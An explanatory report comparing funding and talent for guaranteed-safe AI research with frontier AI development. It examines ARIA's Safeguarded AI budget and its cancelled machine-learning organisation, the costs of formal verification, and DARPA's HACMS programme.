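# Funding and talent for guaranteed-safe AI research compared with frontier AI development

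## What is being compared and how to count it

In guaranteed-safe AI, developers support the claim that a system is safe with a mathematical argument, ideally a proof that a computer can check. A few government programmes and grants pay for the research. Much of it depends on specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying what a system should do and proving that it does so. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, spend billions of dollars a year on computing and staff.

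Frontier AI development clearly has more money and people than guaranteed-safe AI research, but the ratio can easily shift tenfold depending on which research counts as guaranteed-safe and which company costs it is compared with. Both choices require some idea of what guaranteed-safe researchers are trying to build.

### The parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and defined the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They define a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, given the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, an upper bound on the probability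 that it does, or, more weakly, an estimate of that probability that converges on the right value as computing time grows. The definition also requires the specification to reflect society's view of tolerable risk, and the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety, overestimating the possibilities where it cannot be exact.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump on a water tank. In the world model, the pump adds 10 litres a minute when it runs, and users draw between 2 and 5 litres a minute. The specification requires the tank to hold between 10 and 100 litres at the end of every minute. The system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is to run the pump for the next minute whenever the tank holds less than 50 litres. The verifier needs to check only two cases. Below 50 litres, the pump runs and the level rises by 5 to 8 litres, so a tank that began at 10 or more ends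 the minute between 15 and 58. At 50 or above, the pump stays off and the level falls by 2 to 5 litres, which leaves between 45 and 98. A tank that starts within the limits therefore ends the minute within them, and the same argument applies to every later minute. This proof covers every pattern of demand the world model allows, which no number of test runs could do.

In the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification ψ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible set. For the tank, ψ is 1 if the level always stays within the limits and 0 otherwise, and the permissible set contains only 1.

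All of this holds relative to the world model. If a fire crew connects a hose and draws 20 litres a minute, the proof is still valid and the tank runs dry. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Put ε at one in 100,000 per minute and the tank's guarantee is about 98.6% for a day. For a year it is about half of one per cent. (That is a floor and not a forecast, but a floor that low is not worth much.)

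Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue that any safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down. This seems a fair reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, but it does not make the models any cheaper. Possible applications include household robots and stabilising the climate, and projects like those would have to spend a good part of their budget on modelling homes or the atmosphere before anyone could prove anything.

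### Why proofs are expensive to find and cheap to check

Formal verification means proving that a program, design or plan meets its specification in every case the model covers. The tools differ in how much work people must do. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) puts proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq at the most manual end. With these, a person writes the proof and the software checks it. Model checkers are more automatic and explore a system's possible states by themselves. The number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, so model checkers soon run out of memory.

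Arithmetic has the same gap between finding and checking. Someone who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find that 8,051 is divisible by 83, but only one multiplication to confirm that it is not prime if told that it equals 83 times 97. The gap is far larger for proofs about software. Finding a proof means searching among a vast number of possible arguments, while checking it means confirming that each step follows from earlier steps by a permitted rule. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People can inspect that code and need not trust, or even understand, whatever produced the proof.

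Formal verification is the expensive half, and its standard measure is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). Donaldson cites figures of around 165,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of C code. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, puts the work at about 12 person-years and the cost at an estimated $350 per line of code, or roughly $3m for the whole kernel. Code also has to be verified again when it changes. When the seL4 team added one new feature to the kernel, re-verification took about another person-year.

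The effort needed to formally verify a system grows faster than the system's size. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, reports that in the seL4 project the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the property it established, and human effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof, so a property twice as long would take about four times the work. The evidence comes from a handful of large projects, so the exact exponent is uncertain. Still, this pattern helps explain why skilled labour has been the main constraint on formal verification, and why the comparison needs to cover talent as well as funding.

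AI may now be changing this. A language model can propose proofs in bulk, and a wrong proposal only wastes time and computing, because the checker rejects it. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine, a program that runs code from web pages, with a proof that it never crashes on any input. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks. Unlike the seL4 proof, which covers correct behaviour, this one does not show that the engine computes the right answers. Ebner had also not yet released the proofs for others to check, and an AI agent wrote the report itself. Even with these limitations, four weeks of one researcher's guidance is far less than 12 person-years.

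If results like this hold up, part of the cost of verification moves from salaries to computing, which Donaldson warns is expensive. People remain responsible for the specification, because a checker cannot detect that someone has stated the wrong theorem.

### Three circles around the research side

How much money goes to guaranteed-safe AI research depends on how broadly one defines the field. Three definitions are useful.

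The narrow circle contains programmes that aim at guaranteed-safe AI as Dalrymple and colleagues define it. The main example is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The middle circle adds AI-assisted verification of software and hardware, in which AI writes proofs, usually about ordinary programs or chips. It includes Ebner's engine and companies that build proof-writing AI. The wide circle includes all formal-methods research, such as seL4, verified compilers and decades of work on model checking. Most of this research has no connection with AI safety.

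Safety testing at frontier companies does not count toward any of the three. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and say strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Standard test suites are at level 2, and automated attempts to provoke failures are around levels 4 and 5.

Each circle fits only roughly inside the next. ARIA has also sought teams from the economic, social, legal and political sciences to work on how society should govern such systems. Their grants belong in the narrow circle, but a census of formal-methods research would not include them.

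The border between the narrow circle and the middle one is harder to draw. Dalrymple and colleagues' first example of guaranteed-safe AI is translating code from one programming language to another, where the world model is only some constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. If work were classified by technique, nearly all AI-assisted software verification would count as guaranteed-safe AI, and the narrow circle could no longer be separated from the middle one. It is better to classify work by the funder's stated aim.

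However, a programme's aims can change. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 revision of the thesis for ARIA's programme, describes a move from building consensus around "gatekeeper" systems that vet the output of powerful AI towards verification tools for AI agents, starting with cybersecurity. One of the programme's grants supports Keystone, in which Donaldson and collaborators want to verify that the software serving a language model to customers correctly computes the mathematical function defined by the model's weights. Software serving a model that gives dangerous advice would meet this specification as long as it computed the model's output correctly. Keystone therefore belongs in the middle circle if projects are classified by what they aim to prove, but in the narrow circle if they are classified by funder. The practical answer is to count each grant once, under the programme that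 pays for it, although this makes the narrow total somewhat too high.

The comparison depends heavily on which circle is counted. Suppose (all these numbers are invented) that the narrow circle receives $20m a year, the middle one $100m and the wide one $500m, while a single company spends $10bn. The company then outspends them by 500, 100 and 20 times respectively. The narrow circle is the right one for measuring how much society invests in guarantees for AI, and the wide one for estimating how many trained people the field could recruit. The circles should not be mixed, because dividing the narrow circle's $20m among, say, 2,000 specialists from the wide one would wrongly suggest that each receives $10,000 a year.

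### Counting the money

Funders' headline figures usually describe committed money, the sum they have announced for a programme. Awarded money is what they have promised to named teams, and spent money is what they have paid out. These can differ widely. In April 2025 ARIA planned a single £18m award for machine-learning work, but warned in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), that it might fund no team. It later cancelled that part of the programme, and Ammann reports that the £18m went towards tools instead. Anyone who had counted the announcement as an award would have recorded money that no team received for that purpose. Even a signed award may not all be spent. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists projects of 27 and 30 months with a decision after the first 12 on whether to continue.

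Grants also cover several years, while companies report costs by the year, so comparing them requires dividing a grant's total by the number of years it covers. The resulting annualised spending is an average, and because programmes tend to start slowly, it will often overstate spending in the first year.

On the company side, the largest figure is usually capital expenditure, the money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. A company pays for these up front, but its accounts spread the cost over the years it uses them. The same machines are used both to develop models (research compute) and to serve them to customers (inference compute). Research compute is the better match for a research grant because inference is closer to a production cost, but companies do not always publish the split. Some companies rent their computing and report it as a yearly expense instead of capital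 expenditure. Adding that rent to the owner's spending on the same chips counts them twice.

The main mistake to avoid is comparing a multi-year grant total with one year of capital expenditure. In a hypothetical example, a funder budgets $100m for a five-year programme and has so far awarded half of it. A company spends $10bn this year on machines with a useful life of five years and uses 40% of their capacity for research.

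| Figures on each side | Research programme | Company | Company's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year total against one year's capital expenditure | $100m | $10bn | 100 |
| One year of the programme against the same expenditure | $20m | $10bn | 500 |
| One year of the programme against one year's use of the machines | $20m | $2bn | 100 |
| One year of the programme against the research part of that use | $20m | $800m | 40 |
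| One year of awarded money against the research part | $10m | $800m | 80 |

The top line is misleading. Its multiple of 100 matches the third line only because the programme and the machines happen to last equally long; if the machines lasted four years, the third line would be 125. The $2bn is also not the company's whole computing cost for the year, since machines from earlier years are still in use and still in the accounts. The same facts can give accurate ratios anywhere from 40 to 500, so a writer can make the gap look large or small without saying anything false. A ratio is close to useless without a description of both its sides.

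Pay is also hard to compare, because universities pay researchers in cash while frontier companies may pay a large part in shares, which employees typically receive over several years. An offer of $4m in shares over four years adds about $1m a year to someone's pay, but may turn out to be worth far more or far less depending on how the company does. Comparisons should use either cash pay or total pay for both groups. Dividing a grant by the number of people on it gives neither figure, because the grant also has to cover equipment and the university's overheads. Headcounts can mislead too, because a professor who works on a project one day a week counts as one person but fills only a fifth of a full-time post.

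Sums in different currencies should be converted to one currency, preferably at the average exchange rate for the year in which the money moved. A £10m grant is $12.5m at a rate of 1.25 and $13.5m at 1.35, but that 8% difference is trivial next to the factors in the table. The choice of year can matter much more. If a company doubles its spending every year while a grant programme stays level, a ratio based on last year's accounts is wrong by a factor of two.

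## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has committed £59m to Safeguarded AI, the main programme in the narrow circle. Work began in mid-2024 and, according to Ammann, should finish at the end of 2027. Spread evenly over three and a half years, that is about £17m a year.

ARIA still quotes the same total as in its 2025 calls, but it has changed how it plans to spend the money. The original plan had three technical areas. Teams in TA1 would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A single organisation in TA2 would adapt frontier AI models to work with those tools, and teams in TA3 would test the combination in industries such as energy and health care. ARIA hoped the resulting "gatekeeper" would provide the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

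In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the machine-learning organisation. A few months later it dropped the second round of TA3 and turned the applications work towards cybersecurity. It then renumbered the areas, so "TA2" means machine learning in documents from 2025 and applications in documents from May 2026 onwards.

### Where the £59m went

| Call | Sum | Teams | What happened |
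|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1, theory | £3.5m (unconfirmed) | 22 | At least seven projects have closed; most of the others continue |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3, software platform and interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 expected | Contracts unaffected by the cancellations |
| TA1.4, social and political questions | £3.4m (unconfirmed) | Unknown | Contracts unaffected by the cancellations |
| Original TA2, planning grants | £1m | Up to 5 | Teams had 3.5 months to write full proposals |
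| Original TA2, machine-learning organisation | £18m | 1 planned | Cancelled; money moved to TA1 |
| Original TA3, first round | £5.4m (unconfirmed) | 9 | Projects run to their planned end |
| Original TA3, second round | £8.4m (unconfirmed) | None | Cancelled before the call opened |
| New TA2, cybersecurity | £20m offered, £22m awarded | 8 | Due to start in September 2026; still open to applicants |

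ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists the £14.2m, and Innovate UK Business Connect gives the same sum and the expected number of teams. The figures marked "unconfirmed" are less well supported, because ARIA's funding page now describes that work without giving amounts.

The £3.5m figure for theory in particular may be wrong. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which would receive about £159,000 each on average. But the University of Oxford reports £682,000 for one of its projects, on categorical probability. If both figures are right, the other 21 projects share £2.8m, or about £134,000 each. That is possible, since several grants went to independent researchers or very small organisations, but ARIA may also have awarded more than it first offered.

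The bigger problem is that the commitments now exceed the £59m budget. The original calls added up to £53.9m, which left about £5m for everything else. The commitments now total £67.5m, which is £8.5m too much. They consist of the three TA1 calls (£21.1m), the planning grants (£1m), the first round of TA3 (£5.4m), the £18m that ARIA moved into tools and the £22m for cybersecurity. Even without the unconfirmed figures, the £14.2m, £18m and £22m add up to £54.2m, leaving only £4.8m for 22 theory projects, nine TA3 teams, the planning grants and all the work on governance.

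ARIA may have awarded less than it advertised in some calls, used part of the £18m for cybersecurity, or added money without updating the headline total. People outside ARIA cannot tell from the published figures which of these happened or how much money remains unallocated.

The programme seems to have some money left. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that the tools area was fully funded and that the applications area still had funds to allocate. ARIA has since awarded £22m in the applications area and is still accepting proposals. Innovate UK Business Connect lists awards of £2.5m to £3.5m per team and a cut-off of 31 October 2026. ARIA expects to fund only a few more projects and may make no awards in some rounds. One to three more awards would total between £2.5m and £10.5m, but this is only a guess at what remains.

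The yearly average of £17m also hides a steep rise. If the cybersecurity teams spend their £22m evenly from September 2026 to November 2027, they will spend at a rate of nearly £18m a year, more than the average for the whole programme. So £17m is probably too high for 2024 and 2025 and too low for 2027. (These are sums committed or awarded, not spent.)

### What the £18m organisation was for

The machine-learning organisation was the largest item in the original plan. ARIA meant to use it to challenge a common objection to guaranteed-safe AI, which is that training an AI system to produce provably safe solutions would not be economically competitive, even if people could specify safety in the real world.

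The organisation would have fine-tuned an existing frontier model in several ways. For an electricity grid, for example, one version would help engineers turn what they know about the grid into a world model. Another would draw conclusions from that world model quickly, because exact calculation is often impractical. A third would search for proofs that a proposed action is safe, or for a bound on the probability that it is not. The organisation would also train the controller that runs the grid and a backup controller that takes over whenever verification fails. The backup would perform less well but have stronger guarantees.

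ARIA wanted the verified controllers to beat uncertified ones, such as agents built on language models, on both performance and robustness. Success would have weakened the objection but not fully answered it, because a grant-funded demonstration can show that a verified controller works as well as an unverified one without showing that a company would pay the full cost of building it.

ARIA was as interested in the governance of the organisation it would fund as in its research, because it thought the resulting capabilities could be misused. In the June 2025 call for the £18m award, ARIA ruled out for-profit companies and universities as hosts. A frontier company could take part only by creating an affiliated non-profit in the UK with its own board. Applicants could use up to 40 pages to answer questions about the organisation and up to 10 for the technical plan. They also had to show that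 other funders would contribute at least £3.6m if ARIA made the award.

The work was to run through 2026 and 2027, so the grant amounted to £9m a year, or £10.8m with the minimum outside contribution. The specification was ambitious for that budget, since the money had to cover recruiting top machine-learning researchers, whom frontier companies also want, as well as computing and protecting the organisation's model weights from theft.

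### Why ARIA cancelled it

David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time and lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed the same trend. He now expected many of the capabilities the organisation was supposed to develop to arrive soon without ARIA's help.

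By Dalrymple's account, the cancellation took very little time. Close to the application deadline of 1 October 2025, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no one. The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was an option. He agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive when they called him.

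Dalrymple expected to choose nobody because he thought a dedicated team had become much less valuable. He did not complain about the applicants, so this does not seem to be evidence of a talent shortage. ARIA had prepared for something like this by asking applicants to forecast how far general progress in AI would improve their results.

Some evidence supports the prediction. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how the team behind the proof assistant Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to translate the compression library zlib into Lean. The team also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. General-purpose AI had therefore already developed the kind of skill that ARIA would have paid the machine-learning organisation to develop.

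The zlib result covers only part of the organisation's job. A compression library needs no model of the physical world, and its specification fits in a sentence. Success with zlib is therefore weak evidence that general-purpose models will soon write trustworthy models of an electricity grid or train controllers with proofs attached, and that prediction remains mostly untested.

The second cut, in early 2026, had a different justification. The first round of TA3 had funded nine teams, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had originally planned to narrow their application areas to between two and four in July 2026, and the teams were to deliver working products or pilots by the end of 2027. These were meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI, giving customers narrow,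 verified products instead of open access to a chatbot.

That argument assumed that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market. ARIA concluded that events had proved this wrong and dropped the second round. The existing projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may receive extensions. In one project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Guarantees about the physical world require this kind of work, which is slow and specific to one industry. Without the second round, ARIA has no funded route from such models to a deployed product unless HASH and the other teams receive extensions or find partners elsewhere.

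### The May 2026 thesis

In her revised thesis, Ammann keeps the original mathematical ambitions but drops most of the political ones, because she now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by making verified systems much cheaper to produce.

The tools area still has four parts. The theory teams are looking for a common mathematical language in which engineers can combine very different models, such as equations for a turbine and discrete logic for the software that controls it. A second group is building a database for AI agents to work in. Agents could add a theorem only by supplying a proof, and thousands of them could work on different proofs at once. The other two parts cover interfaces for inspecting specifications and the question of whose preferences those specifications should reflect. Ammann compares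 the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the basis of the database language SQL and much of modern data storage.

Under the 2025 plan, the theory teams were to hand over a full definition of the language in September 2026, and the software teams were to finish only about a year later, in August or September 2027. Staff of the machine-learning organisation would then have taken over the code. Nobody has replaced them, and Ammann lists maintenance after 2027 among the programme's open questions. This is a serious gap because the toolkit's most important uses are supposed to come after the programme ends.

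ARIA's *Funded projects* also marks at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, including ones at Edinburgh, University College London and Oxford. Judging by the full list, the programme depends on university specialists in category theory, probability and programming languages, two groups in Tallinn and one in Pisa, and a few people working on their own.

### The cybersecurity awards

The first applications under the new thesis are in cybersecurity, where AI has made attacks easier. In the £20m funding call of May 2026, Ammann cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high severity. Defenders normally have to find and fix such flaws one at a time. A proof that a program always behaves as specified would rule out a whole class of them at once, provided the specification is right.

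Ammann estimates that a robust defence against purely technical attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. She starts from a £5tn cost of cybercrime in 2020, doubles it using what she calls a naive projection, and counts only the 30–40% of attacks that do not rely on tricks such as phishing. Even if the arithmetic holds, this is the value of solving the entire problem, not a forecast of what a handful of teams can do in 15 months.

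Under the call, blue teams build security-critical software and prove its main security properties, and a single, independent red team tries to break it. The teams work in eight-week sprints, with six weeks of building and proving, one week of attack, and one week to study the results and choose the next target. Suggested targets include the software that serves AI models to users, network barriers around critical infrastructure, and proof checkers themselves.

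ARIA planned for three to six blue teams but funded eight projects. It puts their total funding at £22m, an average of £2.75m each, and says their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Donaldson's Keystone project closely matches one of the suggested targets, the software that serves AI models.

It is too early for results. If the teams started on 1 September 2026 as planned, the red team's first week of attacks falls in the middle of October.

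The red team may be underfunded. ARIA budgeted £2m to £3m for it, assuming at most six blue teams. If all eight projects are blue teams and each completes eight sprints, the red team will have to carry out 64 attacks with £31,000 to £47,000 for each, and attack up to eight systems in the same week. Teams that join through the rolling call will add to its work.

### What one team can buy

Each blue team receives about £2.5m to £3.5m for 10 to 15 months. Ammann expects nearly all of it to go to compute and a small technical team, typically two to four people. She estimates that teams will budget up to £200,000 for compute per sprint on average. The table assumes that a team spends the full £200,000 in every complete sprint.

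| | 10 months | 12 months | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | £2.5m | £3m | £3.5m |
| Complete sprints | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Compute | £1m | £1.2m | £1.6m |
| Compute as a share of the grant | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Left for people and other costs | £1.5m | £1.8m | £1.9m |
| Left per person per year, team of four | £450,000 | £450,000 | £380,000 |
| Left per person per year, team of two | £900,000 | £900,000 | £760,000 |

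Compute therefore accounts for at most about two-fifths of a typical grant. The share ranges from 29% for a short project with the largest grant to 64% for a long project with the smallest. These figures are upper limits because Ammann expects an average sprint to cost at most £200,000.

This budget is unusual for formal methods. The seL4 team's main expense was skilled labour, whereas a blue team may spend almost as much on machines as on people, which suggests that ARIA expects AI to write most of the proofs. Four people working for 15 months supply five person-years. Verifying seL4 took 12 person-years by the estimate given earlier and about 27 by the one in Ammann's call (the two presumably count different parts of the work). To match that effort within a single grant, a team would need AI to do roughly 60% to 80% of the work.

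The amounts left per person are surprisingly high. They cover overheads, equipment and travel as well as salaries, but even £380,000 per person per year is a lot for all of these combined. Either ARIA is prepared to pay well for scarce specialists, or many teams will be larger than four. At the stated team size, a £22m funding round, more than a third of the programme's headline budget, would depend on only 16 to 32 technical people across the eight projects.

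### Changes of leadership and outside criticism

Between the end of November 2025 and May 2026, Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Dalrymple had already made the cancellation himself, and Ammann had in effect been running the programme alongside him, so the change of director does not explain the cancellation. It is less clear who leads the programme now, because one version of ARIA's programme page names Ammann as director and another names nobody, without explanation. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, once ran HACMS, an American defence programme on formally verified software, so the agency is unlikely to lose interest in formal methods soon.

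Most outside criticism has been about ARIA as a whole. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that the agency gave more than £50m to American technology companies and venture capital projects, nearly as much as the budget of Safeguarded AI. One award of almost £9m went to a company working on energy-efficient AI that may no longer be trading. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, questioned how such funding benefits the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its money goes to UK-based teams and that its contracts with foreign teams protect British interests.

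The other controversy directly involves a frontier company. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that ARIA's chair resigned in September 2026 over his role at Anthropic. According to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), the arrangements for managing his conflict of interest had lasted five days, and MPs wanted to know how anyone had approved them. Critics could reasonably ask whether an agency so close to Anthropic can fund an independent alternative to the way frontier companies work. But ARIA had abandoned the machine-learning organisation about ten months before Clifford resigned, and Dalrymple's account of that decision attributes it to the programme's staff, the technology officer and the chief executive, and does not mention the chair.

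### Concession or better use of a small budget

The events since November 2025 can be read as a concession to the pace of frontier companies. Dalrymple cited their progress as his reason for cancelling. ARIA had hoped to show that dangerous AI could stay in a secure facility and deliver only verified products, but it gave up on demonstrating this when companies released powerful models openly. The programme now also relies on those companies. ARIA invites its cybersecurity teams to use whatever AI they can get, so some of their compute money will probably go to frontier companies.

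ARIA's programme may also help frontier companies. Dalrymple expects them to use its open-source tools to train their next models, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. He calls this a win for both sides, since better models would make the tools more useful. But a public programme created to reduce the risks of frontier AI could then improve frontier AI, including for uses unrelated to safety, because better formal reasoning can be applied elsewhere.

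The other reading is that ARIA stopped funding a capability that general-purpose models were about to provide anyway. An organisation founded in January 2026 with £9m a year would have had to fine-tune a frontier model and then keep ahead of each new general-purpose model for two years. Proof checking makes this unnecessary, because a team can accept a proof from any model without trusting the model. But better models alone do not supply everything important. For example, the rules that a processor follows often exist only in prose manuals hundreds of pages long, whose ambiguities come to light when two manufacturers interpret them differently. Nobody can prove much about a program's behaviour on such a chip until someone has turned the manual into mathematics.

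The cancellation looks right financially. The £18m was too little to compete in machine learning, but it more than doubled the £14.2m call for the software platform, or nearly doubled funding for the whole tools area if the unconfirmed figures are correct. Dalrymple also cancelled before ARIA had signed a contract, when changing course was easy.

This is a real concession about guaranteed-safe AI. The programme set out to test whether verified AI controllers could compete with unverified ones in places like power grids. It is now testing whether AI can make verified software affordable, a narrower question that does not address the original economic objection. Ammann has not given up on physical systems, and she raises the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that December, so teams chosen in such a call would have less than a year to build something.

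## DARPA's formal-methods programmes

Before Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive, she managed the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which produced some of the best evidence that formally verified software can withstand skilled attackers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supports high-risk research for the US military, funded HACMS from 2012 to 2017. Its yearly budget was close to that of Safeguarded AI, and both programmes aimed to make proofs cheap enough for wider use. But HACMS was meant to protect drones and helicopters from hackers, and almost none of its work concerned AI.

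### What HACMS built

Aircraft, pacemakers and printers all contain embedded computers, many of them connected to networks. When DARPA started HACMS, researchers and hackers had already shown that they could attack such devices remotely. DARPA's *HACMS* programme page describes a plan in which engineers would write a formal specification and a tool would generate the code, along with a proof that the code met the specification. The proofs also had to be composable, so that engineers could build a secure system out of secure components without starting a new proof from scratch.

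DARPA needed to generate code automatically because proofs written by hand would have cost too much. The first test vehicle was a hobbyist's quadcopter with about 100,000 lines of code, of which the researchers rewrote about 80,000. At the $350 per line estimated for seL4, those lines would have cost $28m, more than HACMS received in any single year. The cost would probably have been higher still, because effort grows faster than code size.

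The teams did not prove everything to the same standard. DARPA reported in its 2014 budget book that they had proved full functional correctness for parts of an operating system and for some control systems, and had designed special-purpose programming languages for flight-control software. In its 2015 budget book, it reported that they were generating control systems automatically from high-level specifications. DARPA's description of the 80,000 lines as rewritten with formal methods therefore probably covers a mixture of complete proofs and weaker guarantees.

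One property they proved, non-transitive non-interference, limits how the parts of a system can affect each other. Suppose a drone's camera may send data to its radio, and the radio may send data to the flight controls. Under this property, an attacker who takes over the camera can influence the flight controls only through the radio, where engineers can check whatever passes. The proof holds however skilled the attacker is, provided the hardware behaves as the model assumes.

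### The attacks on the quadcopter and the helicopter

DARPA hired a red team to attack the vehicles before and after the researchers changed them. The early tests found significant vulnerabilities in all four of the programme's platforms. By 2015 the planned test vehicles were a quadcopter, a helicopter, an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car.

DARPA's *HACMS* case study describes the two aircraft tests. The quadcopter's original software was a single block, so an attacker who broke into any part could reach everything else. The researchers rewrote most of the code and divided the software on the quadcopter's mission-control computer into partitions. The red team then failed to break in, and so did hackers at a later public challenge at DEF CON, a large security conference.

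The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a stand-in for a model used by US special operations forces. The red team quickly got into its computer system, moved from there into the flight-control computer, and gained control of the whole aircraft, which Boeing's engineers had been confident nobody could hack. The researchers then secured the helicopter in the same way as the quadcopter, and the red team tried for six weeks to break in again but failed.

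In the next, harder test, DARPA gave the red team access to one partition, which ran the helicopter's camera, and asked them to reach the rest of the system from there. They could not break out of the partition or disrupt anything else. They failed again when the researchers repeated the test in flight with two test pilots on board, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

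The camera test is better evidence for the proofs than the outside attack in the first six weeks. An outside attack can fail because the attackers never find a way in, which shows little about how the system would cope if they did. DARPA tested the boundary that the proofs were supposed to protect by starting the red team inside the system. The flight also answered the practical objection that this kind of security would make the aircraft perform worse.

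The tests do not show how much of the improvement came from proof. The researchers rewrote the code, split it into partitions and verified parts of it, and the red team attacked the result. A conventional rewrite with good partitions might have stopped many of the same attacks. To separate the effects, DARPA would have needed to test a third version of the helicopter, rebuilt at similar cost without proofs.

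Another limitation is that DARPA both paid for the work and wrote the account of it. The DEF CON challenge is useful partly because outsiders took part, but it covered only the quadcopter. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, headlined its report *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*, but Fisher's own claim in it was more careful. She called the systems "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks", which does not rule out attacks outside those classes, such as jamming a radio signal or tricking an operator.

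The red teams in these tests were also made up of people, and AI can now search for vulnerabilities much faster, as the Firefox results cited by ARIA suggest. Six weeks without a break-in is therefore weaker evidence that unverified code is secure, though this does not weaken the proofs for verified code.

### What it cost

Security Affairs, a cybersecurity blog, gave an early estimate of $60m over four years. DARPA's budget books show that HACMS eventually received about $105.7m over six fiscal years. The table sets this beside DARPA's budget for information assurance and survivability, the group of cybersecurity programmes to which HACMS belonged. (American fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.)

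| Fiscal year | HACMS | All information assurance | HACMS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $8.3m | $179.9m | 4.6% |
| 2013 | $16.1m | $169.6m | 9.5% |
| 2014 | $23.9m | $172.1m | 13.9% |
| 2015 (estimate during the year) | $24.0m | $179.9m | 13.3% |
| 2016 | $20.5m | $209.6m | 9.8% |
| 2017 (estimate during the year) | $13.0m | $255.1m | 5.1% |
| Total | $105.7m | $1,166.2m | 9.1% |

The 2012 figure comes from DARPA's 2013 budget book, the 2013 to 2015 figures from the next two editions, and the last two from the 2017 edition. All are budgeted amounts, not money spent.

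HACMS received $72.2m in its first four fiscal years, about 20% more than the press estimate for that period. Most of the remaining difference between the estimate and the programme's total funding comes from the two extra years. The programme also grew in scope, and by 2017 DARPA wanted it to explore formal methods for internet applications as well as vehicles.

Using DARPA's requests instead would have overstated HACMS's funding. The agency asked for $103.6m for 2013 to 2016 alone, but the programme received about $84.4m, nearly a fifth less. The largest gap was in 2016, when DARPA requested $34.5m and HACMS received $20.5m.

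The HACMS total depends even more on what counts as part of the programme than on which budget figures are used. In DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), HACMS is listed as the new name for a project called Assured Mobile Platform. A year later DARPA split off part of HACMS into a separate programme, VET, which looked for hidden malicious functions in commercial software and devices. VET received about $83.2m from 2013 to 2017, so including it would raise the total to $188.9m. It is better left out because it did not aim to prove software correct.

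A third programme, CRASH, makes DARPA's total spending on formal methods hard to calculate because it also funded other work. CRASH received about $109.4m from 2011 to 2016 to design computers that resist attack and repair themselves. Some of its researchers used formal methods to generate hundreds of variants of a network protocol, each with an automatic proof of correctness. Others worked on detecting malicious software or making every computer slightly different, so that one attack would not work on all of them. DARPA's budget books do not divide the CRASH money between these approaches.

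HACMS was a small part of DARPA's budget. The agency requested $2.97bn for fiscal year 2017, the same as the year before, according to AFCEA. HACMS funding was about 0.7% of that sum in 2016 and about 0.4% in 2017. Even within cybersecurity, DARPA spent most of its money on other work, including detecting attacks on the power grid and keeping networks running when attackers flood them with traffic.

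HACMS received an average of $17.6m a year. Safeguarded AI receives £17m a year, which is $21m to $23m at exchange rates of $1.25 to $1.35 to the pound, and inflation since the HACMS years probably accounts for most of the difference. The UK is therefore spending about as much each year on its main guaranteed-safe AI programme as DARPA spent on HACMS to protect a few military vehicles.

### Where the work went next

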